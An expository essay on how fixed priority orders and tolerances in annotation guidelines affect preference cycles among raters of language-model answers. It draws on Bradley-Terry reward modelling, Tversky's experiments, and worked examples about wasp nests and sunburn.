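# Fixed priority orders in annotation guidelines as a remedy for preference cycles

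## How comparisons of answers form cycles, and what a fixed order changes

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that AI developers give to the people who judge a language model's answers. Usually, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Answers differ on several attributes, such as safety, honesty, helpfulness and style, and the attribute that decides one comparison may not decide the next. A rater can therefore prefer answer A to answer B, B to C, and yet C to A, which is called a preference cycle.

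Some guidelines set a fixed priority order to prevent cycles. The rater first compares the two answers on safety, and if one is safer, it wins. If they are equally safe, the rater compares them on honesty, then helpfulness, then style, stopping at the first difference. Economists call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter that differs. The alternative is an overall judgment, in which the rater weighs all the attributes together, so a large gain on one can make up for a small loss on another.

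The guidelines are meant to make verdicts transitive, so that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that without transitivity, a set of answers may have no best member, and the order of comparisons can decide the winner. In a knockout between the answers in the cycle above, if A meets C first, C advances and loses to B, but if A meets B first, A advances and loses to C. Transitivity also matters to developers of language models because of how they later use the comparisons.

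### From pairs of answers to one score per answer

In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training from human feedback, Lambert describes two scales for comparing answers. One has five points, with a tie in the middle. The other, from Anthropic's early work on Claude, has eight points and forces the rater to lean one way. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces each verdict to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training, which discards most of the detail.

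*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, because each answer has one place in the list. A cycle can form only when pairs from different sittings or different raters are combined. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

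The developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

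Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) shows that the probability depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored answer 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to give the raters' choices a high probability, by minimising the average of −log P over the chosen answers.

A single score per answer cannot reproduce a cycle. For A to be the favourite against B, r(A) must exceed r(B). For B to be the favourite against C, r(B) must exceed r(C). Then r(A) exceeds r(C), and the model has to favour A over C whatever the raters said. This holds for any formula in which the higher score wins, Bradley-Terry or not. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the converse as well. Leaving exact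 ties aside, scores that put the preferred answer higher in every pair exist if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so three answers are enough to study the problem. (Their cycles arise from majority votes among raters who are each consistent, but the theorem covers any set of pairwise preferences.)

The Bradley-Terry formula constrains the odds in each pair, not just which answer wins. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for data to fit the formula, which is that the logarithms of the odds must sum to zero around every loop of answers. A preference cycle violates this condition because all the logarithms are positive. Data without a cycle can violate it too. Suppose raters follow a consistent order, A over B over C, but make a mistake one time in ten on every pair. Given 90% for A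 over B and 90% for B over C, the formula predicts nearly 99% for A over C, but the data show 90%. In this example, the scores still put the answers in the right order and only overstate how often raters choose A over C.

A real cycle makes the order itself unreliable. Developers fit the formula whether or not its condition holds, and it always returns some set of scores. If the data contain A over B, B over C and C over A equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, even though the raters preferred one answer in each. If A over B instead occurs twice as often as each of the other two verdicts, the best fit ranks A first, then C, then B. It gives A a 70% chance of beating B, but contradicts the raters on both remaining pairs. The ranking follows the share of its comparisons that each answer won: two in three for A, one in two for C, one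 in three for B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the general result that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers as a Borda count would, a voting method that adds up how many rivals each candidate beats across all the ballots. So the order that a reward model learns from a cycle can depend on which pairs the developers sampled most.

### A cycle in three answers

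Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest. Answer A tells the user to keep away and call a professional, but says little else. Answer B gives full instructions but wrongly claims they always work. Answer C is fairly practical and frank about what works and what doesn't, but leaves out protective clothing. A rater grades each answer from 1 to 3 on three attributes.

| Answer | Safety | Honesty | Helpfulness |
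|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the rater picks whichever answer wins on more attributes. A beats B on safety and honesty, B beats C on safety and helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty and helpfulness. These preferences form a cycle even though the rater misread none of the answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly explains that people's preferences form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

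Counting the attributes on which each answer wins ignores the size of each difference. Compared with B, answer A is one grade higher on safety, one higher on honesty and two lower on helpfulness. A wins by two attributes to one, but if the grades are added up instead, all three pairs tie, since every answer totals six. Bar-Hillel and Margalit place the counting rule in a wider family, in which the chooser assesses the difference on each attribute separately and adds the assessments together. Such a rule avoids cycles if a difference of two always counts for exactly twice as much as a difference of one. Otherwise, cycles are possible.

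People do sometimes choose like this. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, predicted circular preferences when choices depend on many criteria, and tested this with 62 college students choosing among three hypothetical marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. The pattern of ranks is the same as in the table above, with the columns in a different order. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, all in the direction the counting rule predicts. Careless answers would have produced some cycles in the other direction. The other 45 students ordered the candidates consistently, and 21 of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent, as an intelligence-first order would.

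This was an informal experiment with imaginary choices, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit note, and later work gives it less support. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2008) tested for the cycles that majority counting implies and used a statistical model to separate real cycles from errors. Very few participants repeated an intransitive pattern. They chose between risky prospects, which are much simpler than two long chatbot answers, so the result does not show how often raters' preferences form cycles. It does suggest that a cycle seen once in annotation data may be noise, which a priority order would not fix.

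### Why a fixed priority order is transitive

If safety comes first, the three answers rank A, B, C. This order keeps the rater's preferences for A over B and B over C but reverses the preference for C over A. Putting honesty first gives C, A, B and reverses the preference for B over C. Putting helpfulness first gives B, C, A and reverses the preference for A over B. Each of the three removes the cycle, but each ranks a different answer best. The cycle itself provides no basis for choosing among them, so whoever writes the guidelines has to decide.

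Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, say the order takes attributes one at a time and allows no trade-offs, so a better grade on a lower attribute never makes up for a worse grade on a higher one. They quote the decision theorist Peter Fishburn's name for it, a "hierarchy of dictators". Answer A beats answer B if A has the higher grade on the highest-priority attribute on which the two differ. If they differ on none, they tie.

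To prove that this order is transitive, suppose A beats B and B beats C. Let k be the first attribute on the list for which A, B and C do not all have the same grade.

The three answers have equal grades on every attribute above k, so those attributes don't decide any of the three comparisons. At k, A's grade must be at least as high as B's, because otherwise B would have beaten A. For the same reason, B's grade must be at least as high as C's. The three grades at k are not all the same, so A's must be strictly higher than C's. Since k is the first attribute on which A and C differ, A beats C.

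The same argument rules out cycles of any length. The grade at k could never rise from one answer to the next around the cycle, but it would have to return to its starting value, so all the grades at k must be equal after all.

The proof also requires "equal" to be transitive: if A and B are equally safe and B and C are equally safe, then A and C must be equally safe. With grades, this always holds because equal answers have the same number. It fails when "equal" means "close enough", so a guideline that tells raters to ignore small differences can bring cycles back.

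A fixed order can also fail to prevent cycles when an attribute does not apply to every answer. Psychologists have found in experiments that people tend to give more weight to the dimensions that two options share. Bar-Hillel and Margalit illustrate this tendency with three students who each have marks in only two of three subjects. X has an A in English and a B in mathematics, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in mathematics and a B in history. A chooser with this tendency prefers X to Y on English, Y to Z on history and Z to X on mathematics. A fixed order of subjects does not help if the rule is to skip any subject that one of the two students did not take, because each pair has only one subject in common and that subject decides wherever it stands in the order. The same problem would arise with an AI answer that refuses and makes no factual claims. If raters skip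 honesty whenever one answer gives them nothing to check, the proof no longer applies, so the guideline has to specify what honesty grade such an answer gets.

Each answer's grade must also stay the same from one comparison to the next. A rater who compares two answers directly on safety, without grading each one alone, may weigh the danger of the instructions in one pair and the missing warnings in another. Safety then combines several attributes, so the rater can follow the priority order and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on safety alone.

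### Fixed weights remove the cycle as well

With weights of 4, 2 and 1 on the three attributes, A scores 12 + 4 + 1 = 17, B scores 8 + 2 + 3 = 13, and C scores 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. The order is A, B, C, as it was when safety came first, and there is no cycle. Weights of 1, 2 and 1 would give C 9 points, A 8 and B 7, so the order would change, but there would still be no cycle.

No fixed weights can reproduce the rater's three verdicts. If the weights are scaled to sum to 1, A beats B only if the weight on helpfulness, where A is two grades behind, is below one third. B beats C only if the weight on honesty is below one third, and C beats A only if the weight on safety is below one third. Three weights below one third cannot sum to 1. A rater whose overall judgments form this cycle must have changed the weights between pairs or used something other than weights.

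A priority order is therefore only one of many remedies. A remedy works if a single rule determines each answer's standing from that answer's own grades, and neither the grades nor the rule changes from pair to pair. Counting wins does not qualify, even though the rule is the same every time, because the count depends on the opponent. For example, A wins on two attributes against B but only one against C. A weighted total qualifies because it depends only on the answer's own grades. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) similarly notes that reward models that score several attributes separately, such as ArmoRM, remain transitive as long as the final decision rests on a linear sum of those scores.

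A consistent rule can still favour worse answers. "Prefer the shorter answer", for example, is transitive. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* warns that a systematic taste for concise answers or familiar formats fits the Bradley-Terry formula easily but can still reverse the verdict that a rater would reach on reflection. A guideline that ends cycles makes its data easier for a reward model to fit, but whether the data favour better answers depends on the rule.

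### How extreme the order is as a set of weights

On a scale with a limited number of grades, a priority order is equivalent to a set of steeply unequal weights. The 4:2:1 weights are not steep enough to reproduce the order. Under a safety-first order, an answer graded (3,1,1) for safety, honesty and helpfulness ranks above one graded (2,3,3). Under the weights, the first answer scores 15 points and the second scores 17, because two extra grades of honesty and two of helpfulness are worth more than one grade of safety.

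Suppose four attributes are each graded from 0 to 4, with safety as the highest priority, followed by honesty, helpfulness and style. To match this order with weights, one grade of style can have a weight of 1. One grade of helpfulness must outweigh the largest possible gain on style, which is 4, so its weight is 5. One grade of honesty must outweigh four grades of helpfulness and four of style, 20 + 4 = 24, so its weight is 25. One grade of safety must outweigh four grades of each of the other three, 100 + 20 + 4 = 124, so its weight is 125.

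With weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1, the weighted total ranks every possible pair of answers the same way as the priority order, because it treats the four grades as the digits of a base-five number. For example, an answer with a 2 for safety and zeros for everything else scores 250, which beats the 249 scored by an answer with a 1 for safety and full marks for honesty, helpfulness and style.

Ranking four attributes in a strict order, with safety first and style last, and grading each in five steps has the same effect as counting safety 125 times as much as style, even if a team would never write that weight into its guidelines. A reward model can represent this order because there are only 625 combinations of grades to rank. If the model used the weighted totals directly as Bradley-Terry scores, then, all else equal, it would give an answer one grade better on style a 73% chance of winning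 and an answer one grade better on safety odds of about 10^54 to one.

How much the ban on trade-offs matters depends on what one grade means. Goswami and colleagues argue that the ban is unreasonable mainly at the margin, where a slight edge on the top attribute outweighs a large advantage on a lower one. They see merit in the rule where options differ by noticeable steps or not at all, as with two phone models that differ in price by $120 and in storage by a factor of two. Five coarse grades of safety may be steps of that sort. On a finer scale, a smaller difference in safety is enough to outweigh everything else combined. The weights needed to reproduce the order become 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 with ten grades per attribute, and they start at a million with a hundred grades. On continuous scales, no weights can reproduce the order, and neither can any other way of giving each answer a single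 number, a result that goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu in the 1950s.

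## Tversky's experiments: how ignoring small differences brings cycles back

A fixed priority order lets a trivial difference in safety outweigh everything else. Guideline writers may therefore want to add an exception for answers that are almost equally safe, so that the rater treats them as tied on safety and moves on to the next attribute. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that this kind of exception allows preference cycles, and that some people's choices follow the pattern without anyone telling them to.

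### A priority order with a tolerance

Tversky's example is an employer who values intelligence far more than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer picks the applicant with the higher IQ only if the gap is more than 3 points. Otherwise, the more experienced applicant gets the job. Suppose three people apply:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
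| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X and Y are within 3 points of each other, so X wins on experience. Y beats Z for the same reason. But X and Z are 6 points apart, so Z beats X. The verdicts form a cycle even though the employer read every number correctly and used the same rule each time.

Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. The word "semiorder" comes from the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1956 described comparisons on a single scale where people don't notice small differences. Noticeable differences on such a scale are transitive, so if A is noticeably above B and B is noticeably above C, then A is noticeably above C. The absence of a noticeable difference is not transitive, because two gaps that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The proof that a strict priority order is transitive therefore doesn't apply to Tversky's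 rule.

Ignoring small differences does little harm when there is only one attribute, since X and Y tie, Y and Z tie, and Z beats X. A cycle appears when a lower-priority attribute breaks the ties so that X beats Y and Y beats Z, while Z still beats X.

Making the tolerance smaller does not rule out cycles on a continuous scale. Three answers can form a cycle if each step on the top attribute is within the tolerance but two steps together exceed it, and some answers could have that spacing whatever the tolerance. On a scale with whole grades, a tolerance of less than one grade has no effect, but a tolerance of one grade allows cycles. For example, three answers with safety grades of 1, 2 and 3 and helpfulness grades of 3, 2 and 1 would form a cycle if safety is the top attribute.

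A tolerance does not always cause a cycle. If safety comes first with a tolerance of one grade, the wasp-nest answers from the previous section rank A, C, B. Safety decides between A and C, and honesty decides the other two pairs. A cycle occurs only if the lower attributes rank the answers in the opposite order from the top attribute in the pairs that the tolerance treats as ties.

### The five gambles

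Tversky looked for this pattern in choices between five gambles. Each offered a chance of winning a prize and otherwise paid nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble had its own card, with the prize printed as a number and the chance of winning shown as the black part of a disc. The subjects could compare prizes exactly but had to judge the chances by eye. The chances of winning neighbouring gambles differed by 1/24, or about 4 percentage points. Tversky expected some people to overlook this difference and take the larger prize, but to choose e over a because its chance of winning was about 17 points higher. Someone who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

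He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices already leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. He mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember. They could not call a tie. At the end of a session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

People don't always make the same choice twice, so Tversky counted a preference only if a subject chose one gamble over another more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight subjects had intransitive preferences, and the result was statistically significant at the 5% level for five of them. One subject took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose e over a in 85% of the choices between those two. Another explained that he went by payoff when choosing between neighbours, because the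 difference between them was small, and by probability when choosing between the ends, because that difference was big. When Tversky asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the subject replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky also tried different spacings on 36 unscreened students. With the original gambles, 13 of them met the standard he had used to select the eight. Only six did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight did when he cut the steps in the prize to 10 cents. So how often a tolerance leads to cycles depends on both the people choosing and how far apart the options are.

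### Choosing between college applicants

Tversky's second experiment is closer to an annotation guideline, because he told the subjects which attribute mattered most and warned them that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He asked 36 undergraduates to choose which of two hypothetical applicants to admit to a college, based on percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He wrote in the instructions that "Naturally, intellectual ability would be the most important factor in your decision", and that the other two had some value.

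The instructions did not tell anyone to ignore small differences, so any tolerance came from the students. In the first session, the students compared ten applicants whose intellectual ability rose in steps of 3 percentile points while their other two scores fell. Fifteen of the 36 students mostly chose the applicant with lower intellectual ability when the two were one step apart, and mostly chose the one with higher ability when they were far apart.

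Tversky estimated a tolerance for each of the 15 students from these choices and invited them back about two weeks later. He had prepared a new set of applicants for each student, in which neighbours differed by less than the student's tolerance and the two ends differed by more. The tolerances he used ranged from 6 to 24 percentile points, so students who had read the same instructions evidently had very different ideas of what counted as a small difference.

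In the second session, the students chose the less able of two neighbouring applicants 140 times out of 180. When choosing between the most and least able applicants, they chose the more able one 43 times out of 45. About 31% of all sets of three applicants produced a cycle. Tversky calculated that transitive preferences with some random variation would have produced 20%, and that his rule with a tolerance would have produced 30%. One student chose the more able applicant every time and had no cycles.

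None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few flatly denied it. When shown the record, one of them said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After Tversky explained the rule, the same student called it a reasonable way to make choices. Raters who ignored small differences might not notice their cycles either, especially if they saw the three pairs at different times.

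Small differences that a chooser ignores can also add up. Tversky describes a car buyer who plans to spend $2,089 on the simplest model, but then agrees to power steering, a radio and power brakes because each costs little compared with the car. The buyer ends up with every accessory, for $2,593, and would now rather have the simplest model. The same could happen to raters who compare a series of answers, each slightly less safe and slightly more helpful than the one before. If each drop in safety is within the tolerance, they will end up choosing the last answer, even though they would reject it in a direct comparison with the first.

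### Tolerances in an overall judgment

Abandoning the priority order does not prevent cycles if raters still ignore small differences. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, reports a result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about a chooser who ignores any difference within a threshold on each attribute, then adds up the remaining differences using fixed weights. With one attribute, only ties can fail to be transitive. With two, full cycles are possible unless the thresholds are equal after weighting. With three or more, full cycles are possible even then.

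For example, the wasp-nest answers form a cycle if the rater ignores differences of one grade, counts differences of two, and gives the three attributes equal weight. B beats A on helpfulness, C beats B on honesty, and A beats C on safety. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the one that came from counting how many attributes each answer won.

Cycles return because the rule ignores differences just below the threshold, so differences no longer count in proportion to their size. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, any departure from proportion makes cycles possible under this kind of rule. Klimenko shows that cycles remain possible even with a gradual threshold, where the chooser gives small differences less credit instead of ignoring them, unless the thresholds are equal after weighting.

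Sorting scores into ranges before comparing them preserves transitivity, because each option stays in the same range no matter which option it is compared with. Klimenko doubts that people work this way, since they would have to tell apart two very close values on either side of a boundary. A rater faces the same difficulty when deciding whether a borderline answer deserves a 2 or a 3 for safety.

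### How often people's choices follow the rule

Because Tversky chose his subjects for their tendency towards cycles, his main results don't show how common these cycles are. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, offered the same five gambles to hundreds of people without selecting them first. Each person saw every pair twice, so the researchers could estimate how often people choose by mistake. If someone picks the wrong gamble with probability e, their two choices differ with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if 32% of people reverse their choice, the error rate is 20%.

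In the first experiment, the chances of winning appeared as numbers, and most people preferred the better chance in every pair, even between neighbouring gambles. Only five of 417 students repeated the cycle that Tversky's rule predicts for gambles a, c and e. With prizes 100 times as large, one of 327 did. After allowing for errors, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second had truly intransitive preferences among these three gambles, counting cycles in both directions.

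Cycles were more common when the chances appeared only as pie charts, as in Tversky's experiment. The estimate was about 6%, compared with less than 2% when the charts came with numbers. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that people could not tell similar charts apart and so treated the chances as equal. Annotation is more like the charts without numbers, because a rater judging which of two answers is safer has no exact number to read.

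Several earlier studies had found higher rates, including two in which about a third of the participants were intransitive by Tversky's looser screening standard. By the same standard, Birnbaum and Gutierrez found fewer than 10% when they gave the chances as numbers, and 17% among students who saw only pie charts. They could not fully explain the gap. Many of the people who appeared intransitive by this standard also made other choices that a lexicographic semiorder rules out, so they may not have been following Tversky's rule. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found that few people's choices between gambles fit any version of that rule.

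### Cycles from changing priorities

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to counting majorities over repeated choices. They imagine an academic who, given two possible places to meet a student, always picks the one closer to that day's class. The academic teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the order of places A, B and C by distance changes each day. Over many meetings, the academic picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The majorities form a cycle, even though the academic had a transitive order every day.

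The wasp-nest answers can produce exactly these figures. If a rater puts safety first in a third of cases, honesty first in another third and helpfulness first in the rest, they will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A just as often.

Such shifts cannot explain every pattern of choices. Let P(x, y) be the share of the time that someone chooses x over y. If every choice comes from some transitive order without ties, then for any three options

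P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

Any order that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. If a person's choices always follow such orders, even different ones at different times, the rate of choosing x over y plus the rate of choosing y over z, minus the rate of choosing x over z, cannot exceed 1. One of Tversky's subjects chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and a over e only 15% of the time, which gives 1.15. But Regenwetter and colleagues found that with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily push the figures this far over the limit. Six of Tversky's eight subjects exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. In a new experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, only one student exceeded the limit significantly, on two of the sets.

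They also note that Tversky's significance test was faulty. Iverson and Falmagne corrected it in 1985 and found that only one of the eight subjects had significantly intransitive majorities. The subjects also could not call a tie. People who have no preference may choose almost at random, and random choices can produce majority cycles. The same could happen on annotation scales that force a rater to lean one way.

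Shifting between orders may not count as rational. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) compare it to a politician who acts as a firm republican or a committed socialist depending on a coin toss. In the combined data from Tversky's eight subjects and Regenwetter's 18, they found four people whose majority choices were intransitive even though shifts between transitive orders could explain them.

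A reward model cannot reproduce a preference cycle, whether the cycle comes from one intransitive rater or from transitive raters with different priorities. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a strict priority order removes cycles that come from changing priorities, provided that raters follow it and agree on the grades.

### Writing a tolerance into the instructions

The replies to Tversky concern how often people use a tolerance without being told to. They do not change what happens when someone applies the rule exactly. A guideline with a tolerance requires every rater to do what only a minority of experimental subjects did unprompted. OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, for example, made an exception for small differences. A program that applied such a rule would produce a cycle whenever it compared three answers spaced like the job applicants.

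Tversky argued that the rule is not necessarily irrational, because it saves effort and may approximate a person's true preferences well. He had designed his options specifically to make it fail. A language model's answers are not designed that way, but some may still be spaced in a way that produces cycles. For example, when a request is mildly risky, each extra detail can make an answer slightly more helpful and slightly less safe.

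## Three answers about sunburn: what near-ties cost under three versions of the rule

A made-up example shows what a near-tie on safety can cost. A user asks what to do about mild sunburn, and a rater compares three answers. The brief answer tells the user to stay out of the sun and see a doctor if the skin blisters. The medium answer adds cool showers and moisturiser, but doesn't say which moisturisers to avoid. The full answer also explains how long the redness will last, how to prevent another burn and which painkillers help, but leaves out that some people should not take ibuprofen. All three are equally honest. Suppose their true safety and helpfulness, on scales from 1 to 5, are:

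| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 4.1 | 1 |
| Medium | 4.0 | 3 |
| Full | 3.9 | 5 |

A strict safety-first order ranks the brief answer first and the full answer last. But raters have to estimate safety from the text, and they make mistakes. The effect of these mistakes depends on whether the guideline requires raters to compare safety directly, ignore small differences, or grade each answer separately before comparing.

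### Comparing safety directly

Under the strict version of the rule, the rater picks whichever answer seems safer, however small the difference. Let d be the true difference in safety. Suppose the rater perceives d plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The safer answer wins unless the error reverses the difference, so

P(safer answer wins) = Φ(d/s)

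where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than x standard deviations above its mean. With s = 0.5, the results are:

| Difference in safety between neighbours (d) | Safer neighbour wins | Three evenly spaced answers form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (neither is safer) | 25% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 4% |
| 1 | 98% | 0.05% |

The brief answer therefore beats the medium one 58% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Helpfulness has almost no effect on the verdict, because the rater moves on to the next attribute only when they perceive a difference of exactly zero, which almost never happens. The figure would still be 58% if the medium answer were twice as helpful or completely useless.

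Only the ratio of d to s matters. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the same point about a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the amount of noise varies from prompt to prompt. More noise moves the probability towards 50%, so a developer who finds a 58% split on safety cannot tell from that figure alone whether the answers are almost equally safe or the raters are careless.

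The cycles in the table come from the errors. If three answers are equally safe and each comparison is an independent coin toss, the three verdicts have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely outcomes. Six of these match the six possible orders of the answers. The other two are cycles, one in each direction, so a quarter of such triples form a cycle even though the rater follows a strict priority order.

Coin tosses make about a quarter of triples cyclic, which is close to the maximum for a large set of items. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use a formula from the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith for the largest possible number of cyclic triples. With 30 items, at most 28% of triples can be cyclic, and this limit falls towards 25% as the number of items grows.

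Pokharel and colleagues also prove that when items are evenly spaced and noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula, almost all cycles come from close neighbours. In their model, each new item extends the range, so close neighbours make up a shrinking share of all triples and cycles become rarer. But when they had three language models rank people for housing or emergency care, the share of cycles stayed about the same as they added cases. One would expect this if new cases fill in the same range instead of extending it. Answers sampled from a single language model may well fill in the same range too, in which case collecting more of them will not make cycles rarer.

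These calculations assume that the rater makes a new judgment of safety in every comparison. A rater who instead formed one impression of each answer's safety and kept to it would still put the answers in a single order, even if some of those impressions were wrong.

### How the assumed error compares with real raters

The value s = 0.5 is an assumption, but studies of real raters suggest it is not too high. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had called it much better.

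In the sunburn model, a rater who compares the same pair twice reaches the same verdict 51% of the time when d is 0.1, 73% when d is 0.5 and 96% when d is 1. So even the "much better" verdicts were only about as repeatable as the model predicts for a difference of one standard deviation. The comparison is rough because participants were judging overall quality, and some may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. With so few repeats, the gap between 59% and 74% could also be chance. The researchers still used only the "much better" comparisons to test their reward model, because the others were too inconsistent.

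Studies in which raters assign grades give another check. If s is 0.5 and safety values are spread evenly along the scale, two raters who round to whole grades should give the same grade about 61% of the time and differ by two or more grades about 1% of the time. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of trained annotators scored answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. Their scores matched 52% of the time, differed by one point 31% of the time, and differed by two or more points the remaining 17%. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports exact agreement of 46% to 79% on a five-step harm scale, depending on which model wrote the answers. Some of this disagreement comes from raters who are consistently strict or lenient, not from random error.

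Using the same s for every pair is also a simplification. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a measurement whose error depends on the item, the annotator and the context. Model judges are also more consistent on some questions than on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two of them changed about 14% of their verdicts on average when they judged the same answers again, but only 4% to 6% on the median question.

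### Adding a tolerance

Noise in the ratings is a reason to add a tolerance to the guideline. As Klimenko explains, when a perceived difference is much smaller than the usual error, its direction is weak evidence of which option is really better. Suppose the guideline has raters treat safety differences of up to 1 point as ties and compare helpfulness instead. The helpfulness differences in the example are large, so we assume raters never misread them.

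This mostly fixes the problem caused by the near-tie. The brief answer now beats the medium one only 4% of the time, when the rater overestimates the difference in safety by more than 0.9 points. It beats the full answer 5% of the time, down from 66% under the strict version. Cycles fall from 23% to 5%.

The version with a tolerance produces many more cycles when the answers are further apart in safety. Suppose the three safety values are 4.7, 4.0 and 3.3, with helpfulness unchanged. Helpfulness now decides between answers with adjacent safety values, but safety decides between the brief and full answers, which are 1.4 points apart. This is the cycle that Tversky's lexicographic semiorder predicts, and a rater who reads every value correctly produces it every time. With the assumed error, mistakes remove some of these cycles and create a few in the other direction, so a cycle occurs in 43%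 of cases. The strict version produces a cycle in 1% of cases with the same values.

A tolerance also leaves it to chance which criterion decides when the difference in safety equals the tolerance. When one answer is exactly 1 point safer than another, the rater perceives a difference of more than 1 point half the time, so safety decides half the cases and helpfulness decides the rest. Under the strict version, the safer answer would win 98% of the time. The tolerance moves the uncertainty from answers that are almost equally safe to answers that differ by a full point, where a mistake may matter more.

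A guideline could instead tell raters to record a tie without moving on to helpfulness. This makes full cycles less likely but allows other contradictions, such as calling A and B equal, B and C equal, and A better than C. When each of three comparisons can end in a tie, there are 27 possible sets of verdicts. Thirteen fit a ranking that allows ties, and only two of the other 14 are full cycles. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends Kendall and Babington Smith's count to include these other contradictions.

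### Grading each answer once

Under the third version of the rule, the rater gives each answer a whole-number safety grade before comparing any of them. The rater or a program then applies the strict order to the grades, using helpfulness to break ties. Fixed grades rule out cycles, even if some are wrong.

If the rater reads the sunburn answers correctly, all three get a 4 for safety and the full answer wins on helpfulness. But rounding can make a safety difference of 0.02 outweigh any advantage in helpfulness, because an answer with a true safety of 2.49 gets a 2 and one with 2.51 gets a 3. Rounding also treats answers with 2.51 and 3.49 as equally safe, since both get a 3, even though they differ by 0.98.

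When answers are read with some error, the result depends on where they fall on the scale. An error of about 0.35 in reading each answer gives an error of 0.5 in the difference between two answers, because the variances add. With errors this large, the brief answer gets a higher safety grade than the medium one, and so beats it, 18% of the time. If both were half a point less safe, the medium answer would sit exactly on the boundary between 3 and 4, and the brief answer would beat it 31% of the time.

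Real graders also have trouble with boundaries. When Ford and colleagues' annotators disagreed about harm, they were usually one step apart, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Clear definitions don't always solve this. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people sorted images into classes using written rules that distinguished "substantial cloud overlap" from "mostly or completely hidden". Pairs of labellers chose the same class 47% of the time, and the same or a neighbouring class 79% of the time.

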